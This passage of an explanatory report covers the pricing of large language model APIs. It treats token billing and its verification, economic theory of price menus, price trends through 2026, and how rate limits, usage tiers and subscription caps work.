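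More conventional middlemen have problems too. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined 10 commercial aggregators, or gateways. They recalculated the bills from their own token counts and the published rates, and found charges that differed from the announced prices, by as much as 62.8 percent according to Chen and colleagues. They also found signs that gateways had substituted models without telling customers.

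So the market evidence of false claims concerns intermediaries. None of these studies found OpenAI, Anthropic or Google over-reporting tokens or swapping models. A large company has more reputation to lose than an anonymous reseller, and 15 of the 17 shadow APIs had no identifiable company behind them. But Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that concern for reputation has failed to prevent misconduct before, even in closely regulated industries, as when carmakers falsified their emissions data.

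### Other ways to charge, and what they would cost

Some remedies still bill by the token but make the count more reliable. Chatzi and colleagues propose canonical generation, which restricts the model to the token sequence its tokenizer would produce for the same text. They found little loss of quality or speed in their experiments. A customer with the model's tokenizer could then count the tokens in a visible answer exactly.

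Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, the price must depend only on the text. Any token can be split into single characters, so its price must equal the sum of theirs. At four characters per token, Claude Opus 5.5's $20 per million output tokens would become $5 per million characters.

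If a provider charged by the character, its costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from answer to answer. In a simulation with Llama-3.2-1B, a provider with a 20 percent margin under token pricing no longer made a profit on 7.6 percent of answers. These were mostly answers with few characters per token, such as answers to non-English prompts. A provider could set different prices for different characters, but speakers of some languages might then pay more. Charging by the character also does nothing about verbosity, and customers can't count the characters of reasoning they never see.

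Payment by result would remove the reward for padding. The same paper cites an earlier proposal by Saig and colleagues to tie payment to the quality of the text. This could suit coding work where automatic tests can check whether the job is done, but for a legal memo the two sides would have to agree on who judges it. The provider would also bear the cost of failed attempts, and would presumably raise its prices or turn down difficult jobs.

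For hidden reasoning, Hoque and colleagues see more promise in evidence that the provider can't fake. A secure section of the chip could count tokens and sign a receipt. That would be enough to verify the count for visible text, but a provider could still feed it made-up reasoning. Ruling this out would require either proof from secure hardware or cryptography that the model performed the computation, or a third party to rerun the request. The cost at scale is unknown, and customers would have to trust the chipmaker. For now, a customer can set a spending limit, which caps the loss from any overcharging but doesn't show whether it happened.

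## How providers set prices and how prices have moved

What a provider charges for a token depends only partly on the cost of processing it. Training a model costs from about $1 million to $400 million up front, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). Processing another thousand tokens then costs very little, so a provider that charged only this extra cost would never recover what it spent on training. A single higher price would turn away some customers who would have paid more than their tokens cost, and would let others pay far less than they were willing to. Most providers therefore offer several models and plans at different prices.

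### A menu for customers the seller can't tell apart

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the most profitable menu for a seller with no competitors. Each customer has many tasks, and customers differ in how much they value accuracy on each one. More input tokens, output tokens and fine-tuning (extra training on the customer's own data) all make the model's answers more accurate, with diminishing returns. The seller knows how common each type of customer is, but not which type it is dealing with.

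A full description of a customer would be a long list of values, one for each task, and problems of that kind are usually too hard to solve. But under a standard assumption about how tokens turn into accuracy (a Cobb-Douglas production function), the list reduces to a single number:

θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−α−β)) di)^(1−α−β)

Here wᵢ is the value of accuracy on task i, and α and β measure how strongly accuracy responds to input and output tokens. In the paper's main example, α and β are both a quarter, so a customer who puts the same value w on a share s of all possible tasks has θ = w√s. A law firm with a few valuable tasks (w = 0.8, s = 0.25) and a call centre with many low-value ones (w = 0.4, s = 1) both have a θ of 0.4. They buy the same total number of tokens and choose the same plan, so the seller doesn't need to tell them apart.

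The seller can then offer a set of plans, each with a fixed fee and a price per token. The price per token is the processing cost multiplied by a markup:

m(θ) = θ ÷ (θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ))

F(θ) is the share of customers whose index is below θ, and f(θ) is the density of customers at θ. When many customers rank above θ, generous terms at θ are expensive for the seller, because customers who would have paid more might switch to the plan meant for θ. Nobody ranks above the customer with the highest θ, so that customer's markup is 1, meaning the price per token equals the cost.

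The table works this out for three customers in the paper's example, rescaled so that a million tokens cost the seller $1 to process.

| | Small customer (θ = 1/2) | Medium customer (θ = 2/3) | Large customer (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $0.67 | $1.33 | $5.67 |
| Price per million tokens | $2.00 | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Tokens bought | 0.5 million | 2 million | 47 million |
| Total payment | $1.67 | $4.00 | $52.67 |
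| Average price per million | $3.33 | $2.00 | $1.12 |

The result is a volume discount. The large customer could save $5 on the fee by taking the small plan, but would then pay twice as much for every token. (The paper's abstract mentions "higher markups for more intensive users", which is true of the fixed fee but not of the price per token.)

In this example, the seller offers nothing to small customers, those with a θ below a third. They make up 56 percent of potential customers, and all of them would value at least a few tokens at more than the tokens cost. The seller excludes them because a plan cheap enough for them would also attract customers who now pay more. The 56 percent figure depends on the example's assumptions and on the absence of competitors, and in practice many of these people would use a free or open-weight model.

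The seller also earns about a tenth less profit than one that could control how many tokens go to each task. This gives providers a commercial reason to learn what their customers are doing and to sell separate products for different kinds of work.

### How well real price lists fit

A later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), derives contracts in which a customer commits to a budget and spends it on any mix of tokens. The provider charges its own cost for each kind of token, so its profit comes from the commitment. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an explainer on this research from the Toulouse School of Economics, compares the theory with plans on the market. Anthropic's subscriptions, from $20 to $200 a month, offer different amounts of use of the same family of models. OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions offer more use and stronger models. GitHub Copilot, a coding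 assistant, gave subscribers a monthly allowance and charged a fixed price for each extra request.

By April 2026, a single request under the Copilot plan could set an agent working for a long time and use far more computing than GitHub had planned for. GitHub added token-based limits and stopped accepting new individual subscribers, as Willison (2026) reported in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, a running record of price changes. The theory assumes that the seller can measure what it sells, but the number of requests was no longer a useful measure of how much computing a customer used.

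Providers can also set prices by type of customer, rather than relying on customers to sort themselves. In June, Willison estimated using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month, at API prices, on each of two $100 individual subscriptions, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Large companies could no longer buy those plans. A provider can see whether a buyer is a large company, so it can charge that buyer more. Meta instead gives a discount to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. Its Muse Spark 1.2 normally costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, but these customers pay 10 and 20 cents, which is 92 and 95 percent less. Meta must either value the data highly or badly want the customers.

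API prices fit the theory less obviously. Public price lists set a constant price per token, with no subscription fee or general volume discount. TSE takes this as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, because a constant price is the best policy for a seller that wants to maximise total value and charges only its costs. But a constant price can still be far above cost. TSE's explainer also cites a fall of around 90 percent in the price of GPT-4-class ability in 16 months, but cheaper processing or stronger competition could equally explain that. Public lists also leave out private contracts, whose terms are secret. Bergemann and colleagues expect these contracts to include discounts for scale.

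According to the theory, each customer pays the same markup on every kind of token, so the ratio of output price to input price should reflect costs alone. Demirer and colleagues found a median ratio of 3, with higher ratios on more capable models. The higher ratios fit the theory only if output also costs more to produce, relative to input, on those models, which outsiders can't check.

### The record up to the end of 2025

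Demirer and colleagues compiled the broadest published record of these prices, mostly by scraping OpenRouter's website and old copies of it in the Internet Archive. The record begins in July 2023, has gaps until late 2024 and is daily after that. It covers each model's price, speed and usage, but separates price and usage by provider only from April 2025. To compare prices at equal ability, the team used an index from Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks. About half of the models had scores, and those models accounted for 87 percent of the tokens.

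Many of OpenRouter's customers are start-ups and app developers, so they are not typical of the economy. Programming made up nearly half of recent usage, and role-play and technology about 15 percent each. The team therefore checked many of its usage findings against Microsoft Azure's records, which show how many tokens each business customer used each day from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers probably include more large, established firms, but it offered a limited range of models, and the only widely used closed ones were OpenAI's. The price findings are based on OpenRouter's list prices, which exclude private discounts.

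The price of a fixed level of ability has changed the most. In two years, the lowest price of a model that scored as well as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when it launched in March 2023, so a drop of that size would bring the price to roughly 3 cents. The comparison uses the cheapest model that reached the score at each date, rather than following one model's price, and models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally useful.

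Customers moved to better models, so the average price they paid per token didn't fall to a thousandth of what it had been. Throughout 2025 the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million input tokens, while the average for output moved between about $2 and $4. These averages leave out caching discounts, which OpenRouter's records didn't show. If customers cached more text as the year went on, the actual average input price may have fallen.

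Open-weight models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark score, according to a regression on 152 models that also controls for features such as context length and the model's age. Most customers still used closed models. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that customers may care about brand, privacy and support. Differences in ability, as the benchmarks measure it, can't explain a price gap this large, but the gap doesn't show how much of a closed model's price is profit.

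Prices also change less often for closed models than for open-weight models. In an average week, prices changed on 0.9 percent of closed-model usage and 10.5 percent of open-weight usage. At those rates, a closed model's price would change about once every two years and an open-weight model's about once every ten weeks. Closed models mostly stayed at their launch price for as long as they were sold, and every company selling the same closed model charged nearly the same, probably because contracts required it. Open-weight models often had many sellers, whose prices for the same model varied widely. Over roughly a year, the number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 27 to 90, largely because new companies began serving open-weight models.

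Until the end of 2025, then, a closed-model customer who wanted a lower price usually had to change models.

### Do flagship prices fall too?

Du argues that only the prices of cheaper models have fallen steadily. Du sorts 60 launch prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and fits an exponential decline to each. Input prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Both rates are faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For flagships, the estimated halving time was 3.59 years, but the curve explained only 3 percent of the variation in prices.

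Du argues that companies can charge a premium for new abilities until competitors catch up. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, one of the first reasoning models, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 for 55 cents. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at 55 cents if it were inherently expensive. But R1's price is weak evidence of what it cost to run o1, which was a different model, and a new entrant may be willing to sell at a loss.

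The size of the premium is also doubtful. Du reports that reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as non-reasoning models, but this figure is an average of four quarterly ratios that range from 0.51 to 83.3. The largest ratio comes from comparing o1's preview version, at $15, with non-reasoning models that cost 18 cents on average. The premium would be threefold if the comparison were with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, which had launched at $5.

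The study's tier definitions are a more serious problem. Flagships are models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, and economy models cost less than 50 cents. A flagship's successor that launches at $4 therefore counts as a mid-tier model, and the flagship trend excludes its price cut. Du also applies the rule inconsistently. Du's middle-tier example starts with GPT-4 at $30 and GPT-4 Turbo at $10, which should both be flagships. The middle tier's data also go back to June 2020, when OpenAI launched GPT-3 at $60. If those early models had counted as flagships, the flagship trend would probably have been much steeper.

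The flagship trend is based on only 12 prices and explains 3 percent of their variation. That is hard to reconcile with Du's report that the trend was downward in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data. Du also dates a shift to competition-driven pricing to May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 brought much lower prices. Du chose that date by testing many and picking the one with the strongest result, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the evidence.

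Sorting models by their place in a company's range avoids some of these problems. AIMultiple's *llm pricing*, an industry tracker, does this with average launch prices, apparently counting input three times as heavily as output. Large closed models averaged $37.50 in early 2023. By the same weighting, Claude Opus 5.5 now costs $8 and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $4. Creators have also added a more expensive class above these models. That class averaged $20 in mid-2026 and $16 by November. So large models have become much cheaper, but the price of the best model on sale has fallen more slowly because creators keep introducing larger ones.

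### Cuts and increases in 2026

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by 80 percent and that of the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. The price of the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not change. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* noted that the models were only three weeks old, whereas such cuts often come months after a launch. The cuts clearly broke with the usual practice of keeping a closed model's price unchanged after launch.

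When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as its new top model in September, it charged $10 for input and $50 for output, the same as Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. In November Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and about a week later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. Astra's input and output prices fell by 20%, while its cached rate fell by 60%, from $1 to $0.40.

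The table uses Willison's records to compare launch prices in 2026 with the price of the newest model in the same position. Claude Haiku 4.5 is older, and the table shows its July price.

| Earlier model | Input / output | Newest equivalent | Input / output | Change in output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | −20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | −20% |
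| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | −33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | −67% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | −67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | −90% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | −92% |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, small models had the largest price cuts and top models the smallest. This matches the pattern Du described, and here it doesn't depend on sorting models by price. However, the evidence covers only two companies over about half a year.

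Prices also went up. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at an introductory $2 for input and $10 for output, with both rates due to double on 1 December. EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) reported the schedule for Carbon in November. Faisal's *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (2026) and Estadão's *Google dobra preços de API do Gemini 4 Carbon e Argon* report that the increase went ahead as planned. Cached, batch and priority rates doubled too, but prices for two other Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, did not change. Argon and Carbon now cost as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and twice as much as GPT-6.2 Sol.

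### Efficiency, competition and promotion

OpenAI attributes the July price cuts to efficiency gains. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs the models, which helped to reduce serving costs by 20 percent. Experiments that Sol designed and ran also made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If these gains are separate, together they would cut the cost of a token by about 30 percent, which is enough to cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's. The company also mentions better routing and years of earlier improvements but doesn't quantify them, so Luna's costs may have fallen by more than that. But Luna was only three weeks old, so much of that progress must have come before its launch, and its original price probably included a large margin.

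Providers don't have to cut prices when their costs fall. Sol presumably benefited from the same work, but OpenAI left its API price unchanged and instead offered a faster version at twice the price.

Competition better explains which prices fell and when. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that companies facing higher AI bills were switching to cheaper models from developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged business customers' worries about cost in a statement quoted in *better call sol the workhorse*. Luna's new price of 20 cents for input and $1.20 for output was also just below the 25 cents and $1.50 that Google charged for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

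The theory of menus partly predicts this. According to TSE, cheap open-weight models should attract the customers who value AI least, while those who value it most stay with the premium models. A closed provider's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between. OpenAI did leave its top price alone in July, but it made its largest cut on its cheapest model, Luna, rather than the middle one. Perhaps the customers most likely to leave were already using Luna for high-volume routine work, which open-weight models do well.

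Identical prices are also hard to explain by cost. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all charge 10 and 50 cents for short prompts, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra charge the same as each other. The companies use different models and chips, so their costs are unlikely to be equal. They are evidently watching one another's prices. At the bottom of the market, companies have matched prices while cutting them steeply, as one would expect from strong competition. At the top, where fewer companies compete, matching prices could also mean that neither company wants to start a price war, although both cut prices by 20 percent in November.

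Chinese models no longer undercut every American one. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 when it launched in October. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and cost five times as much, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost twice as much. Kimi's discount ranged from nothing to 80 percent depending on the rival, so the 87 percent discount that Demirer and colleagues estimated from 2025 data may be too large for the strongest models today.

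Promotional pricing explains some price changes that efficiency and competition can't. Google doubled Argon's price on a date it had announced at launch, so an unexpected rise in costs can't have been the reason. A low introductory price encourages developers to build and test their software around a model, and some will stay when the price rises because changing models takes work.

An introductory price can also hide an increase. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June at $2 and $10 until the end of August. Its standard price is $3 and $15, the same as its predecessor's. But Sonnet 5, like Opus 4.7 before it, has a new tokenizer, and Willison found that it split an English text into 42 percent more tokens. Reading that text cost about 5 percent less than on the older model during the promotion, and would cost 42 percent more at the standard price. The increase would be about 1 percent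 for the same document in Mandarin.

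## How rate limits and usage tiers work

Providers limit how many requests and tokens an account can use per minute, and usually how much it can spend per month, so they can turn away a customer who is willing to pay the listed price per token. These limits depend on the customer's usage tier.

### The token bucket

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers, the company enforces its limits with the token bucket algorithm. Network engineers have long used the same method to control data traffic. The tokens in the bucket are units of permission, and here each one lets the customer use one token of text. It works as follows:

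1. Each account has a balance, which starts at its maximum, B.
2. The balance refills at a steady rate of r per second and stops growing when it reaches B.
3. When a request of n tokens arrives, the system compares n with the balance. If the balance is large enough, the system subtracts n and accepts the request.
4. If the balance is too small, the system refuses the request and returns error 429, the standard web code for "too many requests".

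In any period of t seconds, an account can therefore use at most B + r × t tokens.

Anthropic's entry tier allows 500,000 input tokens a minute on Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose B, the maximum balance, is also 500,000. After a quiet spell, a customer can send ten prompts of 50,000 tokens at once. The system refuses the eleventh, but the balance grows by 8,333 tokens a second, so the same prompt will get through six seconds later. A customer who keeps using tokens as fast as they arrive will use a million in the first minute, twice the nominal limit, and 500,000 in each minute after that.

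A smaller B prevents such bursts. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. A program that sends two requests at the same moment could then get an error even if it sends nothing else that minute.

Step 3 assumes that the size of a request is known, but nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the company counts either the customer's maximum answer length or an estimate based on the request's length, whichever is larger. A program that allows answers of up to 128,000 tokens can therefore make only seven requests under a limit of a million tokens a minute, even if every answer is one word. Anthropic counts output as the model writes it, so setting a high maximum doesn't use up any of the customer's limit.

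A program whose request is refused should wait before trying again. The error message often says how long. If it doesn't, developers usually make the program wait a little longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment. At OpenAI, failed requests also count towards the limit, so retrying immediately uses up more of it. Waiting doesn't help if the customer has run out of credit, which OpenAI reports with the same error number (Cable, 2026, *OpenAI API Rate Limits*).

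### Several limits at once

Providers set separate limits on different measures of use, such as requests and tokens, and a customer has to stay within all of them. OpenAI gives the example of an account with a limit of 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would use up the request limit but only 2,000 of the tokens.

Anthropic limits input and output tokens separately because they put different loads on the chips. Every standard tier allows five input tokens per output token. On Claude Opus 5.5, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so a customer who used both limits fully, without caching, would spend the same amount on input as on output.

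Whether rate limits count cached text matters a great deal for agents. Anthropic's default input limits exclude text that the model reads from the cache. OpenAI's limits include it, according to Cable. The coding agent in the worked bill above sent 50,000 tokens of cached text and 2,000 tokens of new text with each call. A limit of a million input tokens a minute allows 500 of those calls a minute if only the new text counts, and 19 if the cached text counts too.

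Cached text needs little new computation, which is a reason not to count it toward a rate limit, but it still takes up memory. Counting all text is also simpler. The system can accept or refuse a request before it checks the cache, and customers don't have to guess whether their text is still stored.

Providers also limit how quickly usage can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. Customers who grow faster may get a "slow_down" error even when they are well within their other limits. Anthropic has similar "acceleration limits" but gives no figure for them. When a model is overloaded for everyone, OpenAI returns a different error, 503, so customers can tell whether their own traffic caused the problem.

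### What each tier allows

The table shows the standard paid tiers. The limits are for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the Google tiers are as they stood in July 2026.

| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly spending cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 40 million |
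| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 2 million input, 400,000 output |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 | 5 million input, 1 million output |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 | 10 million input, 2 million output |
| Google Tier 1 | Billing account linked | $250 | Shown in the customer's account |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days since first payment | $2,000 | Shown in the customer's account |
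| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | Shown in the customer's account |

All three companies move customers up automatically. At OpenAI a customer can reach the top tier in one purchase, while Google also requires a waiting period. Google's totals include spending on its other cloud services, so a company that already rents Google's servers may qualify for Tier 3 before it starts using the models. Anthropic doesn't publish a threshold. It may start new customers in an Evaluation tier with limits below those in the table, and customers who need more than the Scale tier allows can negotiate a custom tier.

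Google's system is the hardest for outsiders to plan around. In *Regarding Gemini Models Rate Limit in Paid Tier*, a post on Google's forum, a developer complains that they could not find a clear table of per-minute limits for the paid tiers. Google's enterprise platform uses a different system. Google Cloud's *Standard PayGo* bases a customer's tier on spending over the previous 30 days, so a customer whose business shrinks could presumably move down.

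Spending caps often matter more than the per-minute limits. Running Opus 5.5 at the full Start limit without caching costs $16 a minute, so a customer would reach the $500 monthly cap in 31 minutes. Anthropic then refuses every request until the next month unless the customer gets a higher cap. Even at OpenAI's top tier, a customer who sent Astra 40 million tokens of fresh input a minute would reach the $200,000 cap in about ten and a half hours.

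Per-minute limits have risen sharply. Willison recorded in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit on its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute in 2025. That tier now allows 1 million on a much stronger model. Anthropic's Start tier now allows 2 million input and 400,000 output tokens a minute on Opus 5.5, the same as its top standard tier allowed in 2025.

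### How many users a limit supports

A firm can estimate how many people its product can serve at once by dividing its limit by the tokens that each active user consumes per minute. At 20,000 tokens per user:

- 1 million tokens a minute supports 50 users.
- 4 million supports 200 users.
- 40 million supports 2,000 users.

These figures hold only if demand is perfectly even. Real users send requests in bursts, so some will see errors or delays before average demand reaches the limit.

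When input and output tokens have separate limits, the limit that supports the fewest users determines how many can be served. Suppose each user's 20,000 tokens consist of 18,000 input and 2,000 output. Anthropic's Start tier then supports 111 users on Opus 5.5, because the input limit runs out first. If 80 percent of the input comes from the cache, the input limit supports 555 users, but the output limit supports only 200. Shorter answers would then raise the number of users, but more caching would not.

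Consider a new firm that has bought $5 of credit from OpenAI. On launch day 500 people use its app at the same time and need 10 million tokens a minute. The Build tier allows 1 million, so about nine in ten requests fail. The firm buys another $495 of credit and moves to the Grow tier, which is large enough for 2,000 users. But if it follows OpenAI's advice on growth, it can serve only about 250 people after an hour, and all 500 after an hour and a half. Going from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute would take well over two hours. (The credit itself would last about six minutes if Astra had to read 10 million fresh tokens in each of them.)

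A new Google customer in Tier 1 may be limited to spending $10 in any ten minutes. At Gemini 4 Neon's price of $3 per million input tokens, that pays for 333,000 tokens a minute, enough for 16 users. The firm would have to make its first payment at least 30 days before the launch to reach Tier 3 in time.

So a newcomer that plans ahead can get high limits quite cheaply, at least from OpenAI. A small firm that becomes popular unexpectedly will find this harder. An established customer with spare capacity in its tier has an advantage over both. Cable recommends sending refused requests to a second provider, such as Microsoft Azure, which sells the same OpenAI models under separate limits. Cable's article appears on the website of a company that sells software for this, but the advice is sound if the second account already has a high enough limit.

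### Why providers ration by quantity

When a provider is short of chips, one advantage of a quantity limit over a price rise is that the limit takes effect at once. Demand can double within minutes, and a published price can't usefully change that fast. Even if it did, software that is already running would probably keep sending requests, and its owner would learn about the higher price from the bill.

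A rate limit also protects other customers, because one customer's surge in requests can slow down everyone else's answers. OpenAI gives this as a reason for its limits, which it says ensure fair access. A higher price would discourage surges, but a company that could afford it would still cause delays for the rest.

Price is least useful against fraud, because people using stolen cards or API keys don't pay the bill, but a limit caps how much they can use. This is probably why Anthropic starts new customers on low limits and why Google waits 30 days before granting its top tier, which gives a card's owner time to notice the fraud. Limits also protect honest customers from their own mistakes. Google offers optional per-project spending caps, but PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* notes that they take about ten minutes to kick in and that the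 customer pays for any excess in the meantime. One developer had reported charges rising by $200 in 20 minutes, even after deleting every key.

The tiers also serve a commercial purpose by encouraging customers to concentrate their business with one provider. At OpenAI, a customer who buys $500 of credit gets forty times the limit of one who buys $5. These thresholds are low enough that the effect is small for any well-funded firm.

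### Reserved capacity and priority service

A rate limit sets the most a customer can use, and Anthropic states that its limits are "not guaranteed minimums". Google says much the same. A provider can sell more allowance than it has capacity for, as airlines do with seats, because customers rarely all use their full limits at once. When too many do, some get errors even though they are within their limits.

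Large customers can buy more predictable capacity. OpenAI offers enterprises a Reserved Tier for GPT-5.6 and later models, and a Scale Tier for some others. Even these customers have to reduce their traffic when they get a "slow_down" error. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists response headers that show separate input and output allowances for customers on its Priority Tier.

Other services sell speed or priority by the request. Google's priority service has a default limit of 0.3 times the standard one, and priority use also counts towards the standard limit. The low limit makes sense, since priority means little if everyone has it. OpenAI now treats requests marked "priority" as fast mode, according to its *Changelog*.

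Limits are much higher for work that can wait, since a long queue of it does little harm to other customers. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lets a customer on the Build tier queue 3 million tokens for batch processing and a customer on the Grow tier 15 billion, a 5,000-fold difference, compared with 40-fold for immediate requests.

### Caps on flat-rate subscriptions

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so an extra request costs them nothing until they reach a cap. Caps largely take the place of API prices in limiting use. Coding plans have generally had two caps. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, explains that Anthropic's five-hour limit restrains short bursts, while the weekly limit, introduced in August 2025, restrains sustained heavy use.

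Both companies changed their caps repeatedly in 2026. Anthropic doubled the five-hour allowance for its coding agent, Claude Code, on 6 May. A week later it raised the weekly limit by 50 percent in what it called a limited-time offer (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). It extended the offer four times. When it announced the last extension, on 18 August, it said it hoped to make the increase permanent but that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. The permanent increase, from 14 September, was 25 percent (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026). If that is 25 percent above the original limit, the new weekly limit is a sixth lower than it was during the promotion.

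OpenAI removed the five-hour limit on its coding agent, Codex, and on ChatGPT Work in July, then restored it for $20 Plus subscribers on 25 August. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex and ChatGPT, said the limit would help OpenAI manage its computing capacity while keeping weekly allowances generous. He said it would also help casual users, who often used up their weekly allowance by accident. The more expensive Pro plans kept only their weekly limits, so the customers who paid least had to spread out their use.

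*Codex恢复5小时限额，用户哀嚎* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that people who code only at weekends were especially unhappy because they could no longer use their whole weekly allowance in two days. Some asked OpenAI to lift the limit at weekends or make it optional. Others recalled that Sottiaux had recently said the company wasn't short of computing power. The two statements may be compatible, since a company can have enough chips on average but too few at the busiest hour.

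Many complaints were about unpredictability. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) collects comments from Hacker News and GitHub, where one user wrote that "you can’t plan your usage across the week" because OpenAI often resets everyone's usage to zero without warning. A reset restores the full weekly allowance, so somebody who has saved most of it for a big job gains very little. Codex Resets, a website that tracks the resets, had counted 35 by July, on average 8.9 days apart. The article's collection of comments doesn't measure how common these complaints were, and some of the users quoted thought the $20 plan was excellent value.

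The autumn changes mostly favoured people on expensive plans. In September OpenAI introduced a $500 plan and said it would cut the usage included in its $200 plan, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, a Japanese log of such changes. A month later, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI cancelled the cut and doubled the Work and Codex allowances on the $100 and $500 plans. The next day Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but kept the weekly one.

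A cap can also tighten without any change to its stated size. In November OpenAI told customers that it had been deducting too little from their allowances for some GPT-6.2 requests. After the correction, they reached their limits sooner for the same price. Gupta (2026) notes in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the company gave no figures. Subscribers can't check this kind of change because they don't know how much of the allowance each request should use.

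From December, OpenAI is combining ChatGPT and Codex usage into a single allowance, measured in tokens, on its Plus, Pro and Business plans. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, people who run out can wait, upgrade or buy credits. Those who buy credits pay a flat fee up to the cap and then pay for what they use beyond it.

### How well limits prevent misuse

Rate limits can slow abuse that needs a high volume of requests, such as spam or distillation, but they hinder new accounts much more than established customers. Suppose someone wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each from Opus 5.5 to train a rival model. The output alone would cost $20,000. A new account on the Start tier, which has a $500 monthly cap, would need more than three years to collect it. An established customer on the Scale tier could do it in a little over eight hours and use a tenth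 of the monthly cap.

An abuser can also open more accounts. Forty Start accounts could collect the same million answers in about a month. People already evade subscription caps this way. 凤凰网 describes a busy trade in cheap, throwaway Codex accounts, and quotes a user who joked that their value had risen fivefold when OpenAI removed the five-hour limit. The site suggests that this trade may have been another reason to bring the limit back. To stop this kind of evasion, a provider needs identity checks or other evidence that links the accounts to one person.

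Rate limits do very little to prevent harm when a few requests are enough to cause it. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows 5,000 requests a minute, and a person seeking one dangerous answer may need only one request. A limit low enough to stop that person would make the service useless to everybody else. Providers have to rely instead on the model's refusals, on monitoring and on control over who gets access.

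Rate limits can also miss abuse by individual users. OpenAI sets them for organisations and projects, so one abusive user of a popular app can go unnoticed within the app's much larger allowance. The company therefore advises developers to set limits for their own users and to consider reviewing anyone who exceeds them.

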